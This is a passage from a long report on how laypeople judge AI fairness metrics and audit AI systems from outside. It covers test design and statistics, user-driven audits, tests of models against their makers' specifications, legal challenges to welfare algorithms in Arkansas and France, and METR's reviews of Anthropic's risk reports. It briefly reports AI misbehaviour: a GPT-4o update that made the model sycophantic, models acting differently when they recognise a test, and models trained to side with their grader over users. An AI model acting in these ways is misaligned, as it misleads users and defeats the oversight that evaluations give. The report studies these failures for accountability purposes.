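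Nobody ranked demographic parity first, although it is the metric researchers use most. Seven people chose conditional statistical parity, which compares groups only among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as type of job. Most of the others preferred a metric for individuals. Under counterfactual fairness, changing only a person's age or gender should leave the result the same. Under consistency, similar people should get similar results.

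Some participants without training raised technically sound objections. One pointed out that job type and credit history depend partly on age, so a comparison within job types can hide unfairness to young people. Another noticed that changing someone's gender hardly affected a score when the model gave gender almost no weight, even though differences between groups remained.

All three teams chose to combine conditional parity with an individual metric. Two would check subgroups with conditional parity first and keep the individual metric as a backup, which one member imagined using when somebody complained. The third team reversed the order.

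The experiment shows that people without training can hold a reasoned argument about metrics when they have time, examples and other people to discuss them with. It doesn't show how well they understood the metrics, because Luo and colleagues recorded their preferences but didn't test their understanding. Eight participants found the program mentally taxing, and one called comparing the metrics "mind-twisting". A few people dominated the third team's discussion. A group may also agree on a combination of metrics that is impossible to satisfy, as with the hiring rules, and be happy with the result before anyone has checked whether it is possible.

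Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, skipped the explanations and inferred people's priorities from their choices. They showed 837 American crowdworkers pairs of imaginary job-matching models, with predictions for ten applicants, and asked which model was better. Each person compared twenty pairs. About 89% fell into two clusters with no particular leaning for or against the fairness metrics. One cluster favoured precision, the share of predicted hires who were hired, and the other favoured specificity, the share of rejected applicants whom the model correctly predicted would be rejected.

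These choices would be poor support for a company's claim that the public cares about accuracy and not about fairness. Almost 95% of the participants said that they had developed a machine learning model, so they were not typical of the public. To choose on group fairness, they would also have had to work out rates for Black and White applicants from a table, and *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) cites evidence that even college-educated people can't do such calculations in their heads. The choices may mainly show what people notice in a table.

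### Better explanations, better displays

The form of an explanation affects what people take from it. In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 people about an Austrian algorithm that would have sorted job-seekers by their chances of finding work. The employment service planned to give less help to those with high chances and to refer those with low chances elsewhere. Every participant followed the same flowchart about a fictional job-seeker. Some read comments on it, some heard the researcher explain it, and others clicked on parts of it to learn more.

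The readers had more and deeper difficulties than the other two groups. One, a car mechanic, said he found it easier when somebody explained a thing and he could keep asking questions until he understood. Everyone could say something about whether the algorithm was fair, but people who had struggled tended to give blanket verdicts. The mechanic called one classification fair because it matched his own opinion. By contrast, a participant who had used the clickable version argued that the algorithm had underrated an experienced older man, because restaurants were so short of staff that they would overlook his age. The explanation had let this participant apply his knowledge of the situation.

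This evidence is suggestive at best, because each format had only ten participants and their occupations differed between formats. Participants also couldn't look back at the explanation during the tasks, so some of their errors came from forgetting it. A claimant with a printed explanation would have an advantage over them.

A direct repeat of Saha's experiment would be valuable. The nearest recent study, *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used different metrics and harder questions, most of which required written answers. Thirty-five human resources employees and 35 job-seekers explored a dashboard for a system that suggests vacancies. The researchers had planted biases in the data, so they could check the answers. Most participants correctly named the most disadvantaged group. The human resources employees did no better than the job-seekers,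 and only time spent on the task predicted success.

Their understanding of the dashboard's measures was much weaker, with a median score of 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. How well people felt they understood depended on how familiar they already were with the subject, not on how much they actually understood.

So people can find a bias without understanding the metric that reveals it. The designers deserve some credit for this, but the task was also easy, because the home page already displayed the three groups with the worst overall scores. The overall score is a weighted sum of four metrics, so different weights can put a different group at the bottom. Someone who reads the ranking without understanding the weights can't tell how far it depends on them. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a parole experiment in which non-experts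 saw a chart of an AI system's overall bias while making decisions with the system's help. Their decisions became fairer. People can also act well, then, on a warning they couldn't explain, but they will need the explanation if the system's owner disputes the warning.

### What a short course adds

*We Are AI* (Stoyanovich, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) describes a free public course of five 90-minute sessions, designed to run over about five weeks. People learn in small groups, led by a facilitator who need not be an expert. In the first session, everyone writes a recipe for chicken noodle soup, and the group argues over whose is best. The answer depends on whether the judge is a parent, a chef or a café owner, and on whether taste or ease matters more. The exercise is a good way to teach that an objective is somebody's choice. A later session shows that the mistakes an algorithm is designed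 to avoid depend on goals that people set.

Librarians and other staff at New York University took the course in 2023. On a ten-point scale, their average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.08 to 6.33 in one group and from 4.19 to 5.89 in another. Only 12 people in one group and 18 in the other completed both surveys, and nobody tested what they had learned. Part of the rise may come from familiarity, given what Saha and Verheyden found about confidence. Most participants still described their grasp of algorithms as fuzzy or moderate.

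They also asked for concrete steps that ordinary people could take. Public teaching about AI often lacks this guidance. *AI Literacy* (2026) calls participation in governance the most neglected part of existing frameworks for teaching the public about AI. A course for people who want to contest a system would need to spend less time on how AI works and more on how to read a rule, which records to request and whom to write to.

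### Which mistakes each remedy can fix

None of these studies compares a course with a better display, so it takes some judgment to decide which mistakes each would prevent. A better display should prevent mistakes caused by wording, memory and mental arithmetic. "Half the qualified women got offers" is easier to follow than a statement about false negatives, and a count such as 15 of 30 saves the reader a calculation. People also do better when they can ask questions.

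Training seems more likely than clearer wording to stop people from replacing the stated rule with one of their own, because clear wording did not prevent this in Saha's first study. Training is probably also the way to correct the belief that a system can satisfy every fairness rule at once, and the confusion between the share of flagged applicants who are honest and the share of honest applicants who are flagged. People have to work through an example or two before they stop making these mistakes. The hiring table takes perhaps fifteen minutes with a pencil and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

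False confidence is harder to correct because a course or a polished dashboard can easily increase it. Verheyden and colleagues recommend building checks of understanding into such tools before people use them for serious decisions. A campaign group can check its spokesperson's understanding before a meeting by asking them to explain the disputed rule aloud, with numbers.

Neither remedy helps when the data behind the display are wrong. If police arrest people in one district for things they ignore in another, a dashboard built on arrest records can still show equal accuracy in both, and residents may be the only people in the discussion who know that the policing differs.

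## Testing a system's behaviour from outside

A welfare office or police force can easily dismiss residents who say its system is unfair, but a dated record of the system's answers is harder to dismiss. People can often compile one with ordinary customer access, by asking a chatbot questions or submitting cases to a scoring tool. This takes patience and some arithmetic but no engineering. Many agencies don't accept trial cases from the public, so Stewart proposes a legal right to test altered copies of one's own file.

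### From a complaint to a test

The parent whose daughter received dieting advice might complain that the chatbot "encourages eating disorders", but the company could argue indefinitely about the word "encourages". She and some other parents need a statement that two people could check by reading an answer, such as "When a user says she is fourteen and asks how to eat much less, the chatbot advises her without suggesting that she talk to an adult or a doctor."

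The parents then write the questions. One wording shows only how the model responds to that wording, so they should write several versions of each question. Some can be blunt, others can place the request within chat about a school dance, and a few should run over many messages, as the daughter's conversation probably did. They should also write pairs that differ in one detail, such as the same question from a 14-year-old girl and a 34-year-old woman. If both get the same advice, the model is probably ignoring the user's age.

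Pairs also work for testing scoring tools. These tools normally give the same file the same score every time, so one pair of files that differ in a single entry can show that the entry changes the result. A chatbot's answers vary between attempts, so the parents would have to run each pair repeatedly.

Next they write down what counts as a failure, before they see any answers. For example, they decide whether "look after yourself" counts as suggesting a doctor. People who decide such questions afterwards tend to favour the result they expected. The scoring rule can also determine the result by itself, as *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) illustrates. It uses about 115,000 pairs of questions built from Wikipedia's accounts of controversies. In one pair, the first question asks the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers, and the second asks why it believes they are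 beneficial. A model scores well if its underlying view stays the same, but it also gets full marks for refusing both questions, so a model that refused everything would score 100. The paper reports refusals separately, which lets readers see the problem, and a small group should do the same.

Two people should score every answer independently. Suppose each marks 10 answers out of 100 as failures, and six of those are the same. They then agree on 92 answers, but two people who each picked 10 answers at random would agree on about 82. The scorers therefore achieved 10 of the 18 possible points of agreement above chance. This fraction, about 0.56, is called kappa. It indicates only moderate agreement, so the parents should probably tighten their definition of a failure.

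It helps if the scorers have different backgrounds. Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, found that people from marginalised gender or sexual orientation groups were more likely to rate examples as severely harmful, and that people's own experience of discrimination also affected their ratings. When scorers with different backgrounds disagree, the group should report it, because the disagreement may be the most informative part of the test.

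Each test record should include the date, the product and model name, the type of account and the whole conversation. The Reynolds Journalism Institute advises reporters who audit search engines to clear their browser's cache, cookies and history, and to compare two or more systems as a baseline. By comparing systems, the parents would learn whether their complaint concerns one company or chatbots in general.

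If the company promises a fix, the parents run everything again. They should add new questions on the same theme, in case the company has fixed only the ones they published. Some staff inside companies also want to repeat tests. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with four practitioners who evaluate AI systems, one of whom asked whether she could replay a successful attack under the same conditions after a repair.

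### What the numbers can prove

Suppose the parents ask 60 questions and find no failures. If the model fails each question with probability *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^60. With a failure rate of 5%, that chance is about one in twenty, so 5% is roughly the highest rate the parents cannot rule out at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, after *n* trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

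| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 15% |
| 60 | about 5% |
| 300 | about 1% |

If 14-year-old girls have 100,000 such conversations a year, a 1% failure rate means 1,000 bad ones. A company that reports 60 test conversations without a failure has not ruled out that rate, so its result is weak evidence of safety. A single documented failure, however, proves that the failure can happen.

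Now suppose the model fails 12 questions out of 100, the company announces a fix, and the model then fails 4 out of 100. The rate has fallen by 8 points. The margin of error on that difference is

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.04 × 0.96/100) = 0.074,

or 7.4 points, so the true fall could be anywhere from roughly 0.6 to 15.4 points. The fix may have removed nearly all the failures or hardly any. Even this slightly flatters the evidence, because the formula is unreliable for counts as small as four. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a 6.5% chance of a gap this wide if nothing had changed. With 400 questions in each round and the same rates, the interval would narrow to between 4.3 and 11.7 points, and the parents could say with some confidence that the model had improved.

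They can also learn more from 100 questions by using the same ones in both rounds and counting only those whose result changed. Suppose ten questions went from fail to pass and two went from pass to fail. If the fix had done nothing, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as ten to two would happen only about 4% of the time.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Asking one question sixty times gives good evidence about that question but little about the other ways a girl might ask. The parents' questions also aren't a random sample of real conversations, because they wrote them to find failures, so they should report "12 of our 100 questions" rather than "12% of teenagers". Anthropic similarly warns that the frequency estimates in its own audits are rough because its researchers deliberately search for interesting failures.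 It adds that a difference between models may partly reflect scenarios tailored to one of them. The parents' questions have the same weakness after an update, because they wrote them to catch the old version.

### What users find and what experts find

Users of ordinary products were running tests of this sort long before anyone offered them a method. In 2020, people on Twitter suspected that the site's automatic image cropping favoured white faces over Black ones. They posted test images, built on one another's results and offered counter-evidence. Apple Card holders compared their credit limits and found what looked like a bias against women. Researchers call this "everyday algorithm auditing". *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) notes that users have exposed problems in search engines, rating systems and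 translation software that expert auditors had missed. According to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), some of these efforts led large technology companies to change or withdraw an algorithm.

For *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022), DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues watched 23 people search Google Images for signs of bias, asked them to keep a diary for two weeks, and then brought some of them together in workshops. The diaries produced 160 reports, 74 of them about things people had come across in everyday use. Participants usually spotted the biases the researchers had expected, and also found others. For example, the researchers had chosen the search "wedding" because the results left out gay couples, and many participants pointed out that disabled people were missing too.

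Personal experience guided these searches, and it's the main reason ordinary users find things that experts don't, but it helps less in interpreting what they find. After seeing one or two pictures of a minority, some participants concluded that the results were biased and others that everyone was represented. Seven took the results as evidence of what the world is like. Only 84 of the 160 reports contained any evidence or suggestion that an algorithm was responsible. A scoring rule agreed in advance would have prevented some of this confusion, as would the statistical habit of asking how many such pictures to expect.

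*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) introduced IndieLabel, a program that does the statistical part of an audit for the user. It tests Perspective API, software that publishers use to score comments for toxicity. A user rates about 20 comments. IndieLabel compares those ratings with other people's ratings in Perspective's training data, predicts how the user would rate thousands more comments, and shows the topics on which these predictions differ from Perspective's scores. An audit takes about half an hour. Seventeen people without technical training found the same sorts of problem that experts had reported in earlier audits. They also found that the software missed veiled forms of hate and flagged slurs that the groups concerned had reclaimed, two problems that had received little attention.

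Most of the "opinions" on the screen are predictions, so a careful user would read the comments themselves before reporting a pattern. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) also describes how users disagreed over a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Some wanted it flagged only when it was used as an insult, and others wanted it flagged everywhere. Testing can't settle that disagreement, because it is about what the software should be for.

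*WeAudit* (2025) took the next step by letting users see one another's explorations, then discuss and verify what they find. Over three weeks, 45 users audited Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. Park and colleagues write that these users uncovered subtle failures that others had overlooked, and that practitioners were interested in adding the reports to their regular evaluations. However, a group that settles disputed reports by majority vote can dismiss a harm that only a minority would recognise. It should keep the outvoted reports and ask someone from the affected community to read them.

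AI can now do some of the testing work, but it may also influence what testers count as a failure. Park and colleagues had 71 people test a shopping assistant, once alone and once with AI agents that suggested questions, flagged failures and drafted reports. The average success rate in provoking failures rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with the agents' help. But the testers decided what counted as a failure while they could see the AI's opinion. They chose the same category as the AI for 96% of the answers it had flagged, and they submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. Some of the increase may come from people accepting judgements they wouldn't have reached alone, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. A community group could sensibly use AI to think of questions, provided that people score the answers before they see the AI's assessment.

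*MonitrLLM* (2026) uses real conversations donated by members of a community instead of invented questions. The donors also report what they wanted and whether they got it. These conversations are closer to ordinary life than any test the parents could write, but the people who choose to donate may not represent the whole community.

Experts are better than laypeople at finding problems that show up only across many people or that those harmed don't notice. The newsroom ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, was biased against Black defendants, and no defendant could have seen that from his own score. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that a user manipulated by a chatbot might not realise it, and so couldn't report it. Experts also have the money and software to run hundreds of thousands of tests, as they have done to check whether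 models follow their developers' published rules.

### Testing a model against its own rules

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *SpecEval* that, at a minimum, a company's model should follow the company's own rules as judged by the company's own model. They took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had GPT-4.1 write test questions, and kept 20 for each statement. Anthropic's models followed their rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

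When a company's own model acts as judge, the company can't easily complain that the judge is biased against it. But this can also hide a failure, if the model misreads a rule in the same way when it answers and when it judges. Google's figure needs particular caution because the rules came from a 2022 document for Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot, and Google had not promised that its current models would follow them. The test also used only twenty questions per rule, so a model with a perfect score could still have a failure rate of about 15%. That estimate assumes the questions were typical of real use, whereas Ahmed and colleagues deliberately picked questions that had drawn a mixture of good and bad answers.

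The most useful result for outsiders came from a rule that nearly every model broke. OpenAI's text told its models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. When a question called for it, several models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them down. A first-aid volunteer who read the answers would conclude that the models were right and the rule was badly worded, while someone who saw only the scores would think the models didn't care about emergencies. Outsiders usually test a system to hold a company to its objective, but when a test marks down the right answer, the result is also a good argument for changing the objective.

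In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for rules that conflict. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two respectable values. In one, a user with a board meeting in half an hour wants a punchy paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve costs. The model must either mislead the board or disobey the user by adding a caveat. The researchers gave the requests to twelve models and measured how much the answers differed.

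Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, with three AI models voting on each answer. All five models failed to comply on 0.7% of requests where they gave similar answers, and on 9.7% of requests where their answers differed most. Varied answers should make it more likely that at least one complies, so if a refusal, a full answer and a compromise all break the rules, the most likely explanation is that the rules leave no way to comply. The figure doesn't prove a contradiction, because five models from one company could share a flaw in training. But when Zhang and colleagues read through examples, they found principles that directly contradicted each other.

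They also found the opposite defect. On some requests the models gave wildly different answers and every one passed, so the text was too loose to distinguish a good answer from a poor one. Any two of the three AI judges agreed about 70% of the time, and their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42. Much of their disagreement came from interpreting the same words differently. With a majority vote, all five models fell short on 9.7% of the most divisive requests. If one judge's objection was enough, the figure rose to 49.4%. A critic who quotes either number should explain which voting rule produced it.

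Few community groups could run a study of this size, but they don't need one to make the argument. Someone who can read and understand the rules can pick two, write a request that puts them in conflict, and ask the company which should take priority. OpenAI has revised its text since Zhang's tests, so a critic should first check that both rules are still there.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* breaks Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, and uses an AI agent to pressure models over long conversations. A first check flagged 20 of 205 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as violations of Anthropic's document, but a second review confirmed only four, or 2%. For the older Claude Sonnet 4, the second review confirmed 30 of 200, or 15%. The estimated difference between the models is roughly 8 to 18 points, too large to attribute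 to chance. However, the reviewer was itself a Claude model, and the first check alone would have overstated the newer model's violations fivefold.

### When the text changes

Companies often answer a complaint by revising the published guidelines for their systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) records that in October 2025 OpenAI extended the Model Spec's guidance on self-harm to cover delusions and mania. A support group for people with bipolar disorder might well have asked for that change. The group could then quote the new guidance as a standard, but it would not yet have evidence that the chatbot treats anyone differently. OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Spec "a north star" and says the company is still bringing its systems closer to it.

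A model can also change while its maker's promises stay the same. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Ahmed and colleagues note that this went against OpenAI's specification, so anyone who relied on that document would have expected the opposite. They add that the company blamed the way it had weighted feedback in training.

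A better test score doesn't prove that the model improved, because the company may have relaxed the rules. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models followed its Model Spec much better than its best system had the previous May, and acknowledged that policy changes might account for some of the difference. It believed that most of the gain was real, but outsiders couldn't tell how much of it was.

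If the parents have kept their old transcripts, they can separate the effect of the new rule from the effect of the new model. Suppose the company's original rule required the chatbot to suggest talking to an adult or a doctor, and the new one also accepts a helpline number. The old model failed 12 questions out of 100 under the old rule, and the new model fails 4 under the new rule. The parents score the old answers again under the new rule and find 6 failures. So 6 of the 8 fewer failures came from the change in the rule and only 2 from the change in the model, though the parents may still prefer the new rule.

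### Where outside testing stops

The parents can't be sure that they tested the same model twice. Companies don't always announce updates, and Ahmed and colleagues cite research which found that some providers may serve compressed versions of a model without saying so. Compression makes a model cheaper to run and can alter its answers. A group can partly protect itself by testing on several dates and including a few questions that the promised fix should not affect. If those answers change as well, the model has probably changed in some other way.

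Personalisation causes a similar problem. Participants in one of DeVos's workshops looked at a report that YouTube recommended videos about game design by men. They rightly asked whether the user had turned on personalised advertising, whether the browser was in private mode, and what the person had searched for before, but the report didn't include the answers. Clearing the history shows only how the system treats users with no history, whereas the girl's chatbot may have remembered months of conversation. OpenAI can also vary its rules by age, so a mother who types "I am fourteen" into her own account may not get the safeguards her daughter got. Several families could ask the same questions from their own accounts and compare the answers, which would at least show how much the answers depend on the account.

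Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Anthropic warns about its own audits. Højmark and colleagues found in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026) that training can teach a model to side with its grader over its users or developers. A parent's questions, written in their own words and sent from an ordinary account, probably look less like a test than a laboratory's questions, so amateurs may have a small advantage here.

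The reward criteria are the hardest part to work out from outside, because many different criteria lead to the same answers. Take the invented rubric from earlier, with 4 points for accuracy and 3 for friendliness, and let *w* be the weight on suggesting an adult or a doctor. A stiff, accurate answer with the suggestion gets 4 + *w*, and a friendly, accurate one without it gets 7, so the first wins whenever *w* is more than 3. If the chatbot always gives the first kind of answer, the parents have learned at most that the weight is more than 3. It could be 3.5, in which case slightly more points for friendliness would reverse the result, or it could be 50. The company might also have used no such weight and taught the habit with sample answers. The Future of Life Institute says of Anthropic that it is unclear how much any single training method influences the final behaviour, and asking the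 chatbot more questions won't settle this.

The same limit applies at the benefit office, where trial access would not tell applicants which variable the model predicts. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, lists six methods of auditing algorithms. The one it recommends for finding out what a system optimises is reading the code or a plain-English description of it. GovAI similarly distinguishes evidence about how models behave from evidence about the processes developers follow. Outsiders can gather evidence about behaviour themselves, but for evidence about processes they depend on what the owner discloses or on an organisation the owner lets in, as Anthropic let in the evaluation group METR in 2026.

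## Working with expert organisations

The benefit applicant can describe how the score affected her, and with some help she could test it. She probably can't take the office to court or spend two years arguing over its records. To do either, she needs an intermediary, an organisation that has technical, legal or investigative skills and works between affected people and a system's owner. The kind of intermediary she needs depends on what her case lacks.

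| Intermediary | What it adds | What to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Legal aid office | Free representation, and the power to demand documents in a lawsuit | Could my case settle while the rule stays? |
| Strategic litigator | A test case meant to change the rule for everyone | What happens if the best case isn't the best outcome for me? |
| Investigative newsroom | Data analysis and publicity | Who decides whether my file or name appears? |
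| Technical audit group | A statistical test the owner can't easily dismiss | Who pays, and can the owner block publication? |
| Digital rights group | Persistence with records requests, and people who can read code | Do you want the system fixed or banned? |
| Research institute | Comparison across many systems, and contacts in government | Will you finish in time to help? |
| Frontier-model evaluator | Tests of the most advanced AI models, sometimes from inside the company | Do you work on problems like mine? |

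The last of these would be of little help to the parent with the chatbot complaint, because such evaluators mostly study catastrophic risks. A newsroom or a lawyer would help her more.

Audit groups can sometimes get figures that claimants can't. To find out whether a system singles out migrants, someone has to know which of the people it flagged are migrants, and agencies often say they don't hold that information. In the Netherlands, the non-profit Algorithm Audit used aggregate figures from the national statistics office to examine a student finance agency's checks, and found that the checks had fallen disproportionately on students with a non-European migration background. Eticas, in Barcelona, had no inside access to the Spanish police system that scores the danger to women who report violent partners, so it worked with a survivors' foundation and interviewed women the system had scored.

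Technical skill doesn't guarantee access to a system. GIJN's *How We Did It* describes how Amnesty International's seven-person algorithm lab investigated the Danish welfare agency between 2022 and 2024. The agency's "Really Single" model predicts whether people who claim single person's supplements really live alone, partly from "atypical" living arrangements, a term the law doesn't clearly define. The agency released redacted documents but refused a joint audit and full access to code and data, arguing that the data were too sensitive and that fraudsters would learn too much. It also said it held no demographic figures and routinely overwrote its records of high-risk cases. The lab could still criticise the choice of inputs, but it couldn't measure how often each group was wrongly flagged.

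### Arkansas: winning on procedure

In 2016 Arkansas changed how it allotted home care to disabled people under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Nurses had previously used their own judgement to set each person's weekly hours. Under the new system, an assessor filled in a long questionnaire, and an algorithm used some of the answers to sort people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition hadn't improved.

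Clients called Legal Aid of Arkansas after an algorithm cut their hours of help. They knew what losing 24 hours meant for eating, washing and getting out of bed, but the assessors couldn't tell them why it had happened. Their lawyer, Kevin De Liban, wasn't an engineer either. He used lawsuits to find out how the algorithm worked and which answers moved a person from one group to another. Only about sixty items affected the result. One was foot problems, and an assessor had recorded no foot problems for a person whose foot had been amputated.

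The litigation also exposed mistakes by the software company that installed the algorithm. The company had used a version that failed to account for diabetes, and it had coded cerebral palsy wrongly, so hundreds of people got the wrong number of hours. The University of Michigan professor who designed the method could find such errors because he knew what the calculation should have produced, and De Liban put him in a position where he had to check.

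The state had a reasonable defence of the system, which was that nurses had given different hours to people with similar needs, while a formula treats similar answers alike. De Liban's clients could reply that consistency doesn't help if everyone in a group gets too little care, but the courts never had to settle that argument. The state supreme court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm in 2017, and a county judge struck down the rule in 2018, because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. Making the argument about notice required knowledge of administrative law but very little knowledge of software.

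A procedural win is weak because an agency can give proper notice and adopt the same formula again. Arkansas instead moved in 2019 to a method that calculated each person's hours from the tasks they needed help with. The objective changed, though the court had not told the state what to replace the formula with.

### France: from a claimants' complaint to the code

The French case began with people who had been through the checks. According to *CAF*, by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, two collectives that gather testimony from benefit claimants, Stop Contrôles and Changer de Cap, alerted the group in 2022 to an algorithm at CNAF, the national family benefits agency. La Quadrature du Net (2022) then asked CNAF for its records on the algorithm. The group wasn't sure whom to write to, so it addressed the request to the data protection officer and asked for it to be forwarded if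 that was the wrong person.

CNAF resisted. In 2023, after an opinion from the commission that hears disputes over public records, it released parts of its older code, covering 2010 to 2018, but kept the current version secret.

The analysts could now say what the system predicted. Amnesty International's (2024) English translation of the later court application defines the score as the probability that a recipient has been overpaid. CNAF had justified the system as a way to fight fraud, but it is usually easier to cause an overpayment by mistake than on purpose. Benefits for people with unstable jobs and families have complicated rules, so these people make more errors. Years before the algorithm, one of the agency's anti-fraud managers had written that the benefits themselves generated the risk. A claimant could have made this argument without any training once somebody had told her what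 the score predicted.

In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to strike down the system. Amnesty International's *France* (2024) objected that the system treats single parents, who are mostly women, and people in poverty with suspicion. In January 2026, ten more organisations joined the case, including trade unions, a movement of single mothers and the technical volunteers of Data for Good (La Quadrature du Net, 2026). By then, the French ombudsman had told the court that the algorithm discriminated.

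Some of the best evidence came through CNAF's AI ethics committee. CNAF's minutes list anti-poverty groups among the committee's members, and some of the plaintiffs also sit on it. In 2025 the agency gave the committee an internal study that compared the 5% of households with the highest scores to all recipients. Single parents, low-income households and households with a member from outside the EU were over-represented in the top 5%. The plaintiffs filed the study in court, and CNAF then argued that it was neither reliable nor significant.

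La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the coalition's January brief, responds that nearly everyone the agency checked should fall within the top 5%, because in 2021 the scores led to 254,158 checks among 13.66 million households, or about 1.9%. That is correct, but the top 5% is about 683,000 households and the agency checked at most 37% of them, so the people it checked could differ from the rest of that group. The brief calls this extremely unlikely, and it probably is. CNAF could settle the point by publishing the same comparison for the people it checked.

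The agency published the code of its newest version on 15 January 2026. Its explanatory note gives each variable an odds ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the odds of an overpayment if everything else is equal. In one of the two models, receiving more than €250 a month of an in-work benefit has an odds ratio of 2.7. For a household with a 10% chance of overpayment, this raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 2.7 to 9, which is a 23% chance. An income of twice the minimum wage has an odds ratio of 0.5 and would lower the same household's chance from 10% to about 5%.

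The lawyers needed to know only whether each ratio was above 1. CNAF had argued that it has to know about people's families and incomes to calculate their benefits. The lawyers replied in their brief that using such facts to calculate a payment doesn't treat anyone worse, but using them to choose whom to investigate does. This is a good legal distinction, but the plaintiffs needed the code to apply it to each variable.

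CNAF also conceded that its targeting falls more on low-income households than on better-off ones "by construction", though less on households with no income at all. The coalition treats this concession as an admission of indirect discrimination. CNAF added that choosing files at random, or by the size of the payment, would put pressure on different people. This is its better argument, since any method of choosing will burden somebody, but it doesn't justify putting more of the burden on low-income households.

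The parties also dispute whether the score amounts to an automated decision. European data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing, and CNAF says that a human official decides whether to open a check. The plaintiffs found a sentence in the ethics committee's minutes that undercuts this claim. According to the minutes, inspectors' lists are sorted by score, and inspectors check the top 1% of files almost without exception.

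At the end of January 2026 the Conseil d'État had not ruled, and the coalition expected a hearing that spring. By then CNAF had replaced the version of the model that the plaintiffs originally challenged. The plaintiffs had to request the old code again and add a fallback argument against the new one, in case the court decided that the new model changed the case. The old code gave particular weight to people who worked while receiving a disability benefit. The brief doesn't list that variable among the objectionable factors in the new code, which suggests that CNAF dropped it. Years of public criticism may have contributed to that decision.

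### METR: expertise without independent access

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has engineering knowledge that La Quadrature and Legal Aid lacked, but it cannot invoke a records law when a developer refuses to show it something.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR, an outside expert organisation, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public text along lines the two had discussed. METR had therefore led Anthropic to reconsider its written case, though not necessarily its models.

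The next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the risk that models pursue aims their developer didn't intend. It was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no cuts. METR changed some wording and improved a method after the company's comments.

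METR's reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They had much less confidence in the safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. An equally skilled reader with only that version could not have reached the same judgement. Similarly, if the internal report had omitted something important, the reviewers would have had little chance of noticing.

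Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a different arrangement five days before that review appeared. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require cuts in fixed categories, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

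METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November, drew on extensive non-public data and was more critical. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them doesn't prove that access to the data made the second more critical. Such an effect would be unsurprising, though, because a threshold about research inside the company is hard to check from outside.

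In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would usually have to step aside from an audit.

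Anthropic replies that evaluators need expertise as well as independence, and that they should hold no equity in the company they assess. It compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. METR's criticisms are decent evidence that its friendly relations with Anthropic haven't made it compliant. The comparison with banks is weaker, because banks, unlike AI companies, can't dismiss their examiners.

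### Writing the technical standards

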